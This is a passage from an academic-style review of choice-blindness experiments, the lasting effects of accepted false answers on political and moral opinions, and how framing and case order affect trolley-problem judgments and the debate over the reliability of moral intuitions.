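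In both computer experiments, everyone who answered the question after learning the truth said they had noticed or suspected switches. In the survey, people claimed to have sensed something wrong with only about one in thirteen, or perhaps one in ten, of the reversals they had not corrected at the time. This supports Hall and colleagues, but not decisively. A participant who had noticed would have had to admit that she had knowingly argued to a stranger for something she didn't believe, which may be no less embarrassing than having missed the switch. The survey also had no memory test that could have exposed a false denial.

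People accepted about 53% of the reversals, but some may have noticed a reversal without saying so. If they did this as often as I would estimate for the photographs, almost none of the reversals went unnoticed. At the rate estimated for faces, about 28% went unnoticed. If Hall and colleagues are right that almost nobody was hiding that they had noticed, the figure is close to 53%.

A participant who defends a reversed answer while knowing that she marked the opposite is not confabulating, because confabulation is sincere. She would be arguing out of politeness or a wish to finish the interview, and her moral opinion might be completely stable. A pollster, or an AI system that summarises people's views and asks them to confirm the summary, would still be wrong to take her agreement as proof that the summary is right.

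The topic of a question also seems to affect whether people notice that their answer has been changed. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment by Sauerland and others in which people answered questions about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, and later noticed almost every altered answer. People can check such answers against their memory of what they did. To check an opinion about surveillance, they can only try to recall their earlier answer or think the issue through again, and rethinking it with the reversed statement in front of them may lead them to a different opinion.

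### Who made the mistake?

A person who senses that something is wrong has to decide whether she or the experimenter made the error. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, varied how plausible it was that the experimenter had made it. Their 77 students chose between faces on a computer and explained each choice by clicking one of several buttons, including "I chose the other card". Between the first and second of three switches, some participants saw a fake Windows error message, which an actor playing a researcher came to fix. He either handled the problem confidently or admitted that he didn't really have the skills.

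| Share reporting the switch | First switch (before the error) | Second switch | Third switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent researcher | 15% | 11% | 15% |
| Incompetent researcher | 11% | 44% | 30% |
| No error message | 13% | 13% | 29% |

The incompetent researcher made people about four times as likely to report the next switch. With roughly 25 people in each group, the exact size of the effect is uncertain, and by the third switch the differences could have been due to chance. People who met the competent researcher reported about as few switches as people who saw no error, which suggests that participants assume from the start that experimenters are competent.

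Marchant and colleagues then gave the hint before the experiment. In a second study, the actor posed as another participant in the waiting room and either praised the laboratory or criticized it. Of the 20 students who heard the criticism, 25% reported the first switch, compared with none of the 21 who heard the praise. In a third study, with 442 people online, only the welcome message differed between groups. The effect appeared again on the first switch but was weaker (p = 0.037 on a one-sided test). In both studies, the difference was no longer detectable on the second switch.

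In the second and third studies, people who had reason to doubt the researchers also claimed slightly more often that a face had been switched when it hadn't (2.9% against 0.4%, and 3.9% against 2.4%), as one would expect if doubt made them more willing to speak up. Marchant and colleagues suggest that a switch produces a faint sense of error, that people report it only if it passes a threshold, and that distrust lowers the threshold. They think distrust mainly makes a mistake by the researchers seem more likely, though it may also make objecting less awkward.

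A lower threshold doesn't mean that people had consciously noticed the switches they let pass. They may sense an error too faintly to know what caused the feeling, or even to be sure that anything is wrong. The hints also came before people made the choices that the experimenters switched, so distrustful participants may have looked more carefully. Participants' confidence and the time they took to choose didn't clearly change, which is some evidence against this explanation.

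These results suggest that how often people accept reversed answers in the moral survey depends partly on how far they trust the form. Someone who sees her mark beside the wrong statement has no reason to suspect the paper, so she assumes the error is her own. Hall and colleagues argue that this supports their findings, because people readily admit to misreading a form. But she can also decide that the mark is correct and that she has misremembered her answer. If the experimenter had mentioned beforehand that some copies contained printing errors, people would probably have corrected more of the reversals. They are unlikely to have corrected all of them, since even after meeting the incompetent researcher, more than half of the students did not report the next switch, although the screen had a button for doing so.

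## Whether the reversed opinion lasts

Hall and colleagues' survey of moral opinions didn't test whether a reversed view lasts. Such a test requires sending people home without telling them about the manipulation, then asking them again later. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) did this with political opinions in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*.

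### Two experiments with a week's delay

The first experiment had 140 participants and the second 232, with an average age of about 23. They used a tablet to rate 12 statements about Swedish health care, education and the environment, marking a line from "completely disagree" to "completely agree", and also rated how certain they were. One statement proposed that the state should take over elementary schools from municipalities.

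The experimenter then returned and said that the tablet would show four of the answers again. The software had moved two of them across the midpoint, to a random spot well inside the other half of the line. Half the participants only had to acknowledge each answer, by reading the statement aloud and saying where their mark was and how far they agreed. The other half also had to explain why they held that view. The experimenter did not argue for or against any answer, and participants could change their answers using a button on the screen.

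A few minutes later, everyone filled in a paper questionnaire that mixed six of the old statements with six new ones. They filled in another about a week later and only then learned about the switches.

People corrected 48% of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second. Those who had to give reasons corrected more than those who did not (about 54%, against 45%), but the difference was not significant in either experiment. The table shows how far opinions then moved towards the false answer on a 100 mm scale. The figures are sums of coefficients from a model that combines both experiments.

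| What the participant did | Shift after minutes | Shift after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the false answer and acknowledged it | 19.6 mm | 10.5 mm |
| Accepted the false answer and argued for it | 30.3 mm | 20.2 mm |
| Corrected the answer (acknowledge group) | 3.0 mm | 1.5 mm |
| Corrected the answer (argue group) | 3.9 mm | 1.7 mm |

Arguing increased the shift by about 10 mm, and this difference remained a week later. The shift shrank by 9 or 10 mm in both groups over that week, so arguing made the change larger but did not clearly slow its decline.

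In the first experiment, 73% of accepted answers had crossed the midpoint to the other side of the issue after a few minutes, and 41% had after a week. In the second, the figures were 67% and 47%. Even without alteration, between 11% and 17% of answers changed sides.

### Accepted answers are not a random sample

The software chose at random which answers to alter, but participants mostly accepted the alterations on issues where they had been less sure. In the second experiment, their average certainty was 58 out of 100 for the altered answers they accepted and 77 for those they corrected. Less certain opinions also tended to lie closer to the midpoint of the scale, so a smaller shift could move them across it.

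Comparing all the altered answers, corrected or not, with all the unaltered ones is therefore safer. Altering an answer moved the later rating by about 13 mm after minutes and 5 mm after a week in the first experiment, and by 12 and 7 mm in the second. After a week, 26% or 27% of all altered answers were on the other side of the midpoint, compared with 12% or 17% of unaltered ones. The effect still lasts, but it is much smaller than for the accepted answers alone. Strandberg and colleagues compare their result favourably with a canvassing experiment in which a ten-minute conversation shifted attitudes towards transgender people by around 10 points out of 100, but this comparison works only for the false answers that people accepted.

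The evidence for the effect of arguing has the same weakness. Across all altered answers, giving reasons increased the shift by only about 3 mm in each experiment, and neither increase was significant. Having to argue may have led people with firmer opinions to correct the altered answer, so that the accepted answers in that group came from people whose opinions were easier to change. However, in the first experiment, people's initial certainty hardly predicted how far their opinions moved, which is evidence against this explanation. I think arguing probably increases the change, but the evidence is less clear than the table suggests.

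### Why giving reasons might change an opinion

Strandberg and colleagues favour self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem developed in the 1960s. According to this theory, people often infer their attitudes from what they have said and done, as an observer would. A woman who sees her mark on the "disagree" side infers that she disagrees. If she then hears herself giving reasons, she has more evidence for the same conclusion.

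The size of the shift may reflect how people combine two conflicting records of their opinion. After accepting a false answer, a person has a memory of her original answer and of the one she saw on the screen. If she gives them equal weight, her next rating should fall halfway between them. The false answers were roughly 50 mm from the originals on average, so this would produce a shift of about 25 mm. The actual shifts after a few minutes were 20 and 30 mm, which is consistent with equal weighting, though some choice of weights would fit almost any result.

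The main alternative is cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's theory that people find inconsistency unpleasant and change their attitudes or behaviour to relieve the discomfort. On this account, the woman senses a conflict between her view and her recorded answer, and can resolve it by correcting the answer or changing her view to match.

Strandberg (2020), in *The malleability of political attitudes*, rejects dissonance as the explanation because hundreds of interviews with participants gave no sign of widespread discomfort. This is weak evidence, since people may not mention mild unease they have already resolved. Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, tried a more direct test. They measured how much 118 people cared about being consistent, then altered three of each person's answers a week later. How much people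 cared about consistency didn't predict who would correct the answers, and the researchers count this against dissonance.

However, dissonance theory is mainly about why attitudes change, and the test measured only whether people objected. As *The right face at the wrong place* points out, nobody had yet studied whether people with a stronger preference for consistency change their preferences more after false feedback.

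The self-perception explanation also has a problem. In *Exploring the Mechanism of Choice Blindness*, Olson, Artenie and colleagues asked 145 students about experiential avoidance, the tendency to avoid unpleasant experiences even when they might be useful. One group later explained their real answers to three items. A second group explained answers that the researchers had secretly changed to show less avoidance, and 80% of this group didn't notice. A third group explained similarly changed answers but knew they were hypothetical.

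A week later, both groups with changed answers reported less avoidance on those items. The researchers found no large difference between the groups, but with fewer than 50 students per group on average, they could have missed a moderate one. A student who knew that an answer was not hers could not infer her opinion from it. She may instead have persuaded herself by looking only for reasons on one side and finding some good ones. Olson and colleagues propose two processes, one that depends on believing the answer is one's own and one that comes from explaining it. The change did not spread to other items on the same scale, or to life satisfaction or depression.

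Strandberg and colleagues timed the explanations in their second experiment, which lasted 93 seconds on average. Among people who accepted the false answer, they found no tendency for those who argued for longer to shift their opinions further, as one might expect if people persuade themselves. Strandberg concludes that committing oneself out loud matters more than the quantity of arguments. But time is a crude measure of argument, because a good reason can be given more quickly than several bad ones.

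Among people who eventually corrected the answer, those who took longer moved further towards it. The researchers had the impression that these participants often began defending the false position before backing out. Another possible explanation is that people who were already torn both hesitated longer and changed their ratings more.

### Analytical skill and political involvement

In their second experiment, Strandberg and colleagues also gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three tricky maths problems. Each additional problem solved raised the odds of correcting a false answer by about half. The researchers don't know whether high scorers remember their original answers better or have thought their opinions through more carefully. The scores did not predict how far people's opinions moved.

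Self-rated political involvement did not predict correction (p = 0.84), although political scientists usually expect involved people to have firmer opinions. Members of political parties seemed to correct more often, but the sample included only about 18 of them and the result was not significant. Left-leaning participants also corrected more. Strandberg and colleagues put this down to the sample, in which far more people placed themselves on the strong left than on the strong right.

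The 2019 experiment with 118 people again found no clear effect of political interest or involvement. It used blunter statements, such as "the monarchy should be abolished", and sometimes moved an answer from one end of the scale to the other, yet people corrected only 58% of the altered answers. The extremity of the original answer clearly predicted whether people corrected the change, while their ratings of the issue's importance and of their commitment to their view added little to the prediction.

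### Votes, candidates and religion

During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*) tried to change people's voting intentions, which may matter more to them than their opinions about school policy. Participants marked how they intended to vote on a line from certain support for the left-wing coalition to certain support for the right, then rated 12 issues on which the coalitions disagreed. For 113 participants, the experimenter secretly replaced the answer sheet with one that favoured the other side.

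Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. The experimenter then added up the answers with them. For 92% of participants, the total favoured the coalition opposite to their original leaning, and all of them accepted it as their own. When they marked their voting intention again, it had moved 15.9 mm towards the false total, compared with 1.7 mm towards the true total in a control group of 47.

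In the researchers' headline figure, up to 48% of voters were willing to consider changing sides, when polls found about 10% undecided. But this includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after. Only 10% switched from one coalition to the other, and another 19% went from a definite choice to undecided. The researchers explained the trick in the same session, so nobody knows whether any of these changes would have lasted until election day.

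Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the study before Argentina's 2015 presidential election and got a different result. Trained magicians interviewed 56 people in Buenos Aires, who noticed 40% of the altered answers. No one who had favoured a candidate changed their voting intention. Some explained that they had strong feelings against the other party, and others said the questions had missed what mattered to them.

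In an online version with about 3,100 people, 5% changed their voting intention after seeing altered answers and a false summary, compared with 3.9% of the control group (p = 0.24). This was a weaker test because it altered only two answers per person and moved them just past the midpoint. The live version is stronger evidence because it closely followed the Swedish procedure. People can evidently accept a false record of their views on several policies without changing how they intend to vote.

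*Depolarizing American voters* (2020) reports a 2016 study in which Strandberg, Olson and others altered Americans' comparisons of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on leadership traits to make the answers look more moderate. Most participants then explained why they were so open-minded. But their overall ratings of the candidates didn't differ from those of a control group, and the researchers claim only that people saw themselves as more open "at least momentarily".

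Religious attitudes appear easier to move. In *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) report three studies in which many participants endorsed and justified reversals of their beliefs, for example about life after death or whether religion is a force for good. Believers noticed the reversals no less often than atheists did. Attitudes measured afterwards had shifted toward the false answers. The effect was very large (d above 1), but its size doesn't show how long the change lasted.

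### A change that disappeared

The clearest case of a change that faded comes from *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014), which reports a computer version of the face experiment run in Singapore. Participants rated every face a few minutes later, and 25 of them did so again after about two weeks.

In pairs where people had simply chosen a face, they at first rated it 0.68 standard deviations above the rejected one. In switched pairs, the gap was only 0.38. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.54 and 0.55, so no sign of the switch remained. But Taya and colleagues tested so few people that they could easily have missed a shift half as large as the original. About half the shift survived among Swedes who merely acknowledged a false political answer. The topic may also matter, because people who have argued against state-run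 schools can remember their argument and use it again, but have little to remember about why they found one stranger nicer-looking than another.

### If some participants noticed and kept quiet

Covert detection is less of a problem for the evidence on lasting change than for the acceptance rates. Someone who noticed the switch and privately kept her old opinion might repeat the false one a few minutes later to match what she had just told the experimenter. She has much less reason to do so after a week, on a new questionnaire that includes other statements. Some of the decline over that week may come from people dropping the pretence, but covert detection alone can't easily explain the shift that remained.

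If a third of the accepted answers came from people who noticed they were false and didn't change their opinions, the averages in the table would understate the shift in everyone else. The others would have moved about 16 mm after acknowledging the false answer and 30 mm after arguing for it, even a week later.

The results from students who knowingly explained hypothetical answers suggest that people who notice the switch and politely argue along may also change their minds. If so, a lasting change doesn't prove that a person failed to notice the switch.

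A lasting change does not mean that the old opinion is gone. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate how sympathetic faces looked and then altered three of the ratings by three points out of ten. Participants missed about 41% of the changes. But when the researchers told them that some ratings were false and asked for the originals, they gave the altered rating in only 3% of cases. Strandberg and colleagues told people about the switches only after the last questionnaire, so the effect that lasted a week came from a false belief that nobody had corrected. Telling them sooner might have undone much of it.

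### From policy questions to trolley cases

All the evidence for a change lasting a week comes from Swedish policy questions and a few items about avoiding unpleasant experiences. The other experiments concerned votes, candidates, religion and faces. None of them reversed someone's verdict on a case like Switch or Push and measured it again later. Strandberg and colleagues list personal values as a subject for future research.

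Reversed trolley judgments may or may not last, and we can only guess from experiments on other topics. Someone who reconsiders a school reform after a week may rely on the arguments she remembers, including those she invented for the side she originally opposed. If she rereads Push, though, she has the whole case in front of her, and most people dislike it at once, so her original verdict may return. A reversal on Switch may last longer, because people's verdicts on it already shift more with the order of the cases.

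## Judgments after reflection and side-by-side comparison

People who judge only one version of a case have little chance to notice that they would judge another version differently. The effects of wording and order might therefore shrink if people compared both versions and thought about their reasons.

Seeing both versions of a case does not by itself eliminate framing effects. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested four types of moral framing effect by having the same people judge both versions. They concluded that their results strengthened the evidence against the reliability of some moral judgments, which suggests that people did not answer both versions alike. The meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues also found a clear effect of wording in such experiments. But a person who judges two versions in sequence may not connect them, and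 often can't go back and change her first answer.

### A second chance to answer

In *Fallible but improvable*, Luptakova, Voorhoeve and Galizzi (2026) let people answer again. The source is a conference abstract with two tables of results, for a talk at the annual meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology in July 2026. The researchers ran a pilot with 148 people, an exploratory study with 451, and then a preregistered online experiment with 1,313.

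Participants judged five pairs of cases on a six-point scale. The researchers considered the two cases in each pair morally equivalent, so they counted any gap between the two ratings as an inconsistency. Each person's five gaps add up to a score between 0 and 25. Participants then judged the cases again in one of three groups. The control group saw the cases on separate screens, and the second group saw both cases of a pair on one screen. The third group also saw both cases on one screen, but only after looking at their own first answers and saying whether these were consistent.

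| Second round | Average score before | Average score after | Reported reduction | Unequal pairs that became equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate screens (control) | 5.11 | 3.68 | 23% | 38% |
| Side by side | 5.10 | 2.98 | 38% | 52% |
| Side by side, with consistency prompt | 5.26 | 2.82 | 48% | 51% |

Much of the improvement came from simply answering again, since the control group's inconsistency fell by 23%. Side-by-side comparison reduced inconsistency by another 15 points, a clear but small difference (d = 0.27). The prompt reduced it by a further 10 points, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .069, N = 862 in the two groups compared).

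The prompt looks even less useful on other measures. The reported reductions seem to be averages of each person's percentage change, which give a lot of weight to people who started with low scores, since a change from 1 to 2 counts as a 100% increase. The group averages in the table fell by 28%, 42% and 46%, so on this measure the prompt added only about 4 percentage points. The prompt also didn't raise the share of unequal pairs that became equal, though it may still have a small benefit.

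People who openly recognised their inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, but some recognised it and changed nothing, while others became more consistent without recognising it. Asking people to check their own answers may also be a poor way to expose a conflict. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 814 and 1,623 people, in which participants spotted inconsistency more readily in someone else's judgments than in their own. They spent longer checking other people's answers, but this explained only a fraction of the difference.

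The abstract doesn't include the scenarios, so readers can't check whether the paired cases are equivalent. Someone who sees a morally relevant difference between them has no reason to give them the same rating. Participants may also have guessed why they were asked the same questions twice and tried to look consistent. This could explain part of the reduction in every group, and the side-by-side layout makes the purpose easier to guess.

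A lower score also doesn't mean that people agree more with each other. Suppose two people both rate the first case of a pair 2 and the second 5. When they reconsider, one settles on 2 for both cases and the other on 5 for both. Each is now perfectly consistent, but they used to agree about both cases and now differ by three points on each. The abstract doesn't report which of their two ratings people changed, so we can't tell whether comparison brought their views closer together.

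Order effects can also increase this kind of consistency. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger study, people gave Push and Switch the same rating more often when they saw Push first. If the two cases are morally equivalent, as some philosophers think, these people were more consistent only because of which case they read first.

### Choosing between two rescues

Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, made the comparison harder to avoid by putting two trolley cases into one story. They asked 300 people online what they would do. One group faced Drop, with five workers to save, and another faced Switch, with three. A third group faced both emergencies at once, with time to flip one switch or do nothing.

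The options save different numbers of people, so that each choice fits only one of three principles. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible should choose Drop. Someone who accepts the doctrine of double effect should choose Switch. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to cause harm actively should do nothing.

When participants judged a single case, 75.5% would divert the boxcar and 41% would drop the man. When participants faced both cases together, only 18.1% chose to divert the boxcar, while 45% chose to drop the man and 37.2% did nothing. Barak-Corren and colleagues conclude that comparing the cases leads people to reject the doctrine of double effect.

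The fall from 75.5% to 18.1% exaggerates the change, however. People who would take either action when it is the only one available can take just one when both are on offer, and many will naturally prefer to save five. Suppose that everyone willing to drop the man is also willing to divert the boxcar, and saves the five if she has to choose. The separate answers then predict what people would choose if comparison changed nobody's mind:

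| Choice | Predicted from separate answers | Actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one to save five | 41% | 45% |
| Divert to save three | 34.5% | 18.1% |
| Do nothing | 24.5% | 37.2% |

On these assumptions, support for diverting fell by about half, which is only a little more than chance could easily produce with roughly 100 people per group. Support for Drop rose slightly, and support for doing nothing rose more. So comparison seems to have moved people away from the middle option towards two principles that disagree about both cases. In later experiments, people who had to choose one of the two harmful actions preferred the one that saved more lives.

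Someone who accepts double effect can choose to divert without being inconsistent. But people rarely put that doctrine into words. Barak-Corren and colleagues cite earlier research in which most people who judged the two kinds of case differently could not explain why, and only a small minority clearly appealed to intention. "Save the most lives" and "do no harm" are much easier to state. Joint evaluation may therefore favour principles that are easy to state, which are not necessarily better.

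Side-by-side judgments are also open to framing effects. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six studies with 719 people in total. It found that which of two killings people judge worse can reverse depending on whether they judge them separately or together, and on how researchers ask the question. Barak-Corren and colleagues describe another experiment, in which people rated pushing a man, diverting the trolley and doing nothing side by side. Pushing always caused one death and doing nothing always caused five, but the number of deaths from diverting varied. Ratings of pushing fell when diverting caused two deaths, close to the toll from pushing, and ratings of doing nothing fell when diverting caused four, close to the toll from doing nothing.

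### Reasons, intuitions and reflection tests

An experimenter can also ask people to think about their reasons instead of showing them a second case. According to Greene's theory, careful thought should make people pay more attention to consequences, and so be more willing to sacrifice one person for five. Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski tested this in three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 people (described in Kara-Yakoubian, 2025, *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*).

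Participants judged 48 dilemmas. Some thought about reasons for their answers, and others relied on their first intuitions. The dilemmas varied in their costs and benefits, and in whether a moral norm favoured or opposed the action. This let the researchers separate the influences of consequences, moral norms, and a general preference for acting or not acting.

In all three experiments, thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms: they became more likely to oppose actions that caused harm and to support actions that prevented it. Sensitivity to consequences rose only in the second experiment. People's general preference between action and inaction shifted towards action in the first experiment, towards inaction in the second, and did not shift in the third. In the third experiment, another group thought carefully about their intuitions and showed no similar increase in sensitivity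 to norms. Differences in how long people took did not consistently explain the results, so what people think about seems to matter. But the researchers did not control which reasons came to mind, and suggesting particular reasons might have had a different effect.

Taking a test of reflective thinking, a weaker prompt to reflect, did not detectably change people's philosophical answers in the preregistered experiment reported in *Reflection-Philosophy Order Effects and Correlations Across Samples* (Byrd, 2025). Participants took the test either before or after answering questions about ten thought experiments from ethics, epistemology and the philosophy of mind. Answering the philosophical questions first improved their test scores. More reflective people did answer some of the philosophical questions differently. For example, they were more likely to deny that a justified belief counts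 as knowledge if it is true only by accident. The lack of an effect from taking the test first is a reason not to assume that reflecting caused these differences. It is weaker evidence about what happens when people reflect on the cases themselves, because solving test problems doesn't require thinking about any case.

Neither project tested whether reflection makes people's judgments less sensitive to changes in wording or case order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this by having participants wait 15 seconds and instructing them to reflect, and found no sign that the order effect shrank.

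### Beliefs that move to fit a verdict

A person who reflects on a hard question may also change the beliefs she is reasoning from. Runagall-McNaull, Kashima and Laham studied this at the University of Melbourne in *A coherence-based approach to moral trade-offs* (2024). Participants imagined leading a developing country and deciding whether to approve a coal mine. One adviser argued for the mine and another against it, each making seven claims. These included claims about values, such as whether human welfare or the environment should come first, and about facts, such as how many jobs the mine would create.

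Participants rated their agreement with all 14 claims before and after reading the advice. In the first study, of 251 people in Britain, 118 approved the mine and 132 rejected it. The two groups had started with similar views, but each moved towards the claims that supported its own verdict, so they ended up further apart.

Runagall-McNaull and colleagues measured two properties of these beliefs, with agreement rated from −1 (complete disagreement) to +1 (complete agreement). *Coherence* is high when a person agrees to a similar degree with the claims on one side. Each pair of such claims contributes 1 minus the difference between their ratings, so ratings of 0.8 and 0.6 contribute 0.8, while 0.8 and −0.4 contribute −0.2. *Consistency*, as they use the term, is how strongly a person's beliefs support a given verdict, which is different from treating similar cases alike. Each measure rose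 independently of the other.

The second study divided 600 Melbourne students into four groups. One repeated the first study. A second read the dilemma but rated the claims again before giving a verdict. A third read about the country's coal, environment and human welfare without weighing them against each other, and a fourth read a history of pasta. The two camps moved apart in the first two groups but not in the last two. So people's beliefs can shift towards a verdict before they state it, although those in the second group may have reached one privately. The pasta group's results make it unlikely that the camps moved apart just because ratings drift when people answer the same questions twice.

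The results fit a process in which people adjust their beliefs until those beliefs support one verdict. Ordinary persuasion could also explain some of the results. If some people found the pro-mine adviser more convincing and others the opponent, the two camps would also move apart and vote accordingly. Persuasion alone would not explain why people's agreement with the claims on each side became more uniform, but a generally convincing adviser might have that effect.

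Either way, the study bears on reflective equilibrium. Suppose a woman deciding whether to approve a mine considers three claims: the mine will create many jobs, human welfare comes first, and the environmental damage will be tolerable. She accepts the first two but not the third. If she reaches coherence by changing as few beliefs as possible, she will decide that the damage is tolerable and approve the mine. If she had also doubted the claim about jobs at the start, the same rule would have led her to stop believing that human welfare comes first and to reject the mine. Both sets of beliefs are coherent, and which one she reaches depends on a single starting belief.

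That starting belief might depend on the wording of the first question she read. In the same way, someone who judges Push first may condemn Switch too and settle on a principle against all killing, while someone who judges Switch first may approve of it, condemn Push, and settle on double effect. Each could then defend a coherent position. This is possible but not established, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger study did not find that case order changed how many philosophers endorsed double effect.

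People may be confident in their judgments despite this problem. In both Melbourne studies, people were more confident when their *final* beliefs supported their verdict more strongly. Rawls wanted to exclude judgments that people make with hesitation, but if revising their beliefs makes people confident, they may stop hesitating without getting closer to the right answer.

The participants moved apart even though they read arguments from both sides. A defender of reflective equilibrium can fairly say that a 30-minute survey only begins the process, and that people should go on considering opposing arguments. Runagall-McNaull and colleagues don't know how long the changes last, but cite evidence that revised beliefs can influence other judgments for several hours. A much longer process, whether real or simulated, might bring the two camps back together or settle each more firmly in its position.

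## Whether these effects make moral judgments unreliable

In 2008, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used framing effects to attack moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in holding some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. By an intuition he means a strong, immediate moral belief, such as the belief that it is wrong to push the man in front of the trolley. In this debate, a "frame" can be an order as well as a wording. Demaree-Cotton sets out his argument in steps, roughly as follows:

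1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where these are unreliable, and they ought to know this, then the intuitions are not justified unless people can confirm them by inference from other beliefs.
2. If moral intuitions are subject to framing effects, they are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that step 3 is true.
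5. So moral intuitions in those circumstances are not justified without confirmation by inference.

Step 2 doesn't require anyone to know the moral truth. Suppose a woman would call diverting the trolley wrong if the question were worded as killing one person, but not if it were worded as saving five. The wording doesn't change the act, so one of her judgments must be false, even if nobody can say which.

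Sinnott-Armstrong then extends the conclusion to moral intuitions in general. He thinks that anyone who knows the research should assign a large probability of error to each of their intuitions until they have a special reason to think that one is safer. Hermann (2017) disputes the inference that, because the general error rate is high, every moral belief needs confirmation. Russ Shafer-Landau, an intuitionist, insists that no change of wording or context would shake his belief that it is wrong to torture a child.

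*Moral Intuitionism Defeated?* describes and then disputes an argument that even intuitions that turn out to be reliable cause trouble for intuitionists. According to this argument, a reason to think an intuition is reliable is also a reason to believe its content, so the intuition now has inferential support. Demaree-Cotton answers that removing a reason for doubt is different from providing support. Someone who learns that a thermometer isn't broken loses a reason to distrust it, but doesn't learn the temperature from that.

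### How often the frame decides the verdict

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step for the sake of argument and objects to the second. People are justified in believing what they see, even though eyesight sometimes misleads them. So the argument has to show that there is a large chance that framing determines the verdict, not just that framing can change an intuition. She points out that Sinnott-Armstrong never calculates this chance from the studies. He doesn't set an exact limit, but he says a belief is unjustified if its holder should put the probability of error as high as 45%.

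She estimates the chance from the gap between two groups, which is strictly a minimum. In the Göttingen experiment with five trolley cases, 32% of participants disagreed with diverting the train when they judged Switch first, and 68% did when they judged it last. The gap is 36 points, so she estimates that 64% would have given the same verdict in either order. For a weaker effect, take the philosophers in the 2012 study, of whom 62% endorsed the doctrine of double effect in one order and 46% in the other. The gap of 16 points means that 84% would have answered the same way. (The 3-point gap in the 2015 study would make it 97%.)

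Across thirty statistically significant effects from seven papers, average reliability is about 80%. Demaree-Cotton thinks this is probably high enough for an intuition to count as justified until someone finds a reason against it. Her list doesn't include the disease problem, in which participants don't give a moral verdict and whose 50-point gap would imply a reliability of only 50%.

However, *Reliable but not home free?* (Andow, 2016) points out that people can be consistently wrong, so an 80% chance of giving the same verdict does not imply an 80% chance of being right. The table applies this point to the two examples. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, that equal numbers of people see each order, and that nobody's verdict shifts in the opposite direction to the overall trend.

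| | Switch, Göttingen students | Double effect, philosophers in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in either order | 64% | 84% |
| Answer depends on order | 36% | 16% |
| Wrong because of the order they saw | 18% | 8% |
| Wrong in either order | 32% | 38% if the doctrine is true, 46% if false |
| **Total wrong** | 50% | 46% or 54% |

Someone whose answer depends on the order is right in one of the two orders, so order causes only half as many errors as there are people it can sway, which supports Demaree-Cotton. But the total error rate is above 45% in both examples, whichever answer is correct, because the people whose answers don't depend on the order disagree with each other. Most of the error comes from this disagreement. A sceptic could argue from that disagreement instead, but would also have to claim that none of these people has good reason to think she is right. Philosophers also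 discuss these cases largely because people disagree about them, so the totals are little evidence about the reliability of moral beliefs that nearly everyone shares.

People also differ in ways the average doesn't show. Someone who approves of diverting the train after condemning Push has resisted the influence of the order, so the order probably didn't produce her verdict. Of the 68% who disapprove of diverting the train after judging Push, more than half (36 out of 68) would have approved if they had judged Switch first. Demaree-Cotton uses the average because people outside a laboratory rarely know which frame they have encountered or how it influences them. But a philosopher who has just read a paper that discusses Push before Switch can know both.

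Demaree-Cotton expects framing to matter less for most other moral judgments. Research outside ethics suggests that it has less influence on people with strong attitudes or a personal stake, and trolley cases are strange and difficult. But her list includes an ordinary lie, from an experiment by Haidt and Baron. Nick is selling a 1984 car, a model with a known defect, and tells the buyer that only the 1983 cars had it. When participants judged this first with a stranger as the buyer and later with a friend, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse. In the reverse order, 66% did. So order can influence judgments about everyday wrongs too, though here it affected how participants compared two lies, and probably not whether they thought lying was wrong.

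Outside the laboratory, people may also encounter several frames at once. If three frames worked independently and each had a 20% chance of determining a judgment, the chance that at least one did so would be 49%. Demaree-Cotton knew of no research on how frames combine, so the true figure could be much lower. The studies also do not show whether everyone is vulnerable a fifth of the time or a fifth of people are vulnerable all the time.

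### The strength of an intuition

Andow is willing to grant that most verdicts survive reframing, but he worries that framing changes how strongly people hold them. He imagines John and Jane, who both think it is wrong to claim benefits without legal entitlement and that the state should support people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first point and Jane about the second, so they will probably favour different benefit systems. Framing could therefore change which theory a philosopher accepts without reversing any of her verdicts.

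This influence could outlast the frame. Andow imagines a student whose class on climate change and future generations always comes straight after one on reproductive ethics. If this order makes the claims of future people seem weaker to her, she may dismiss some arguments too quickly, and later choose a different topic for her graduate work.

People's verdicts are more stable on the cases they feel confident about. Andow argues that this doesn't show that strong intuitions are less affected by framing, because the same pattern would appear even if framing moved every intuition by the same amount. On a six-point scale of agreement, a one-point drop from 4 to 3 turns agreement into disagreement, but a drop from 6 to 5 leaves the verdict unchanged.

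His evidence is weaker than his argument. He relies mainly on average ratings from Wiegmann and colleagues' trolley cases, but most of those averages crossed the midpoint of the scale, so many participants must have changed their verdicts as well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants judged Push slightly less harshly after Switch, which is a better example because the average stayed well on the "bad" side.

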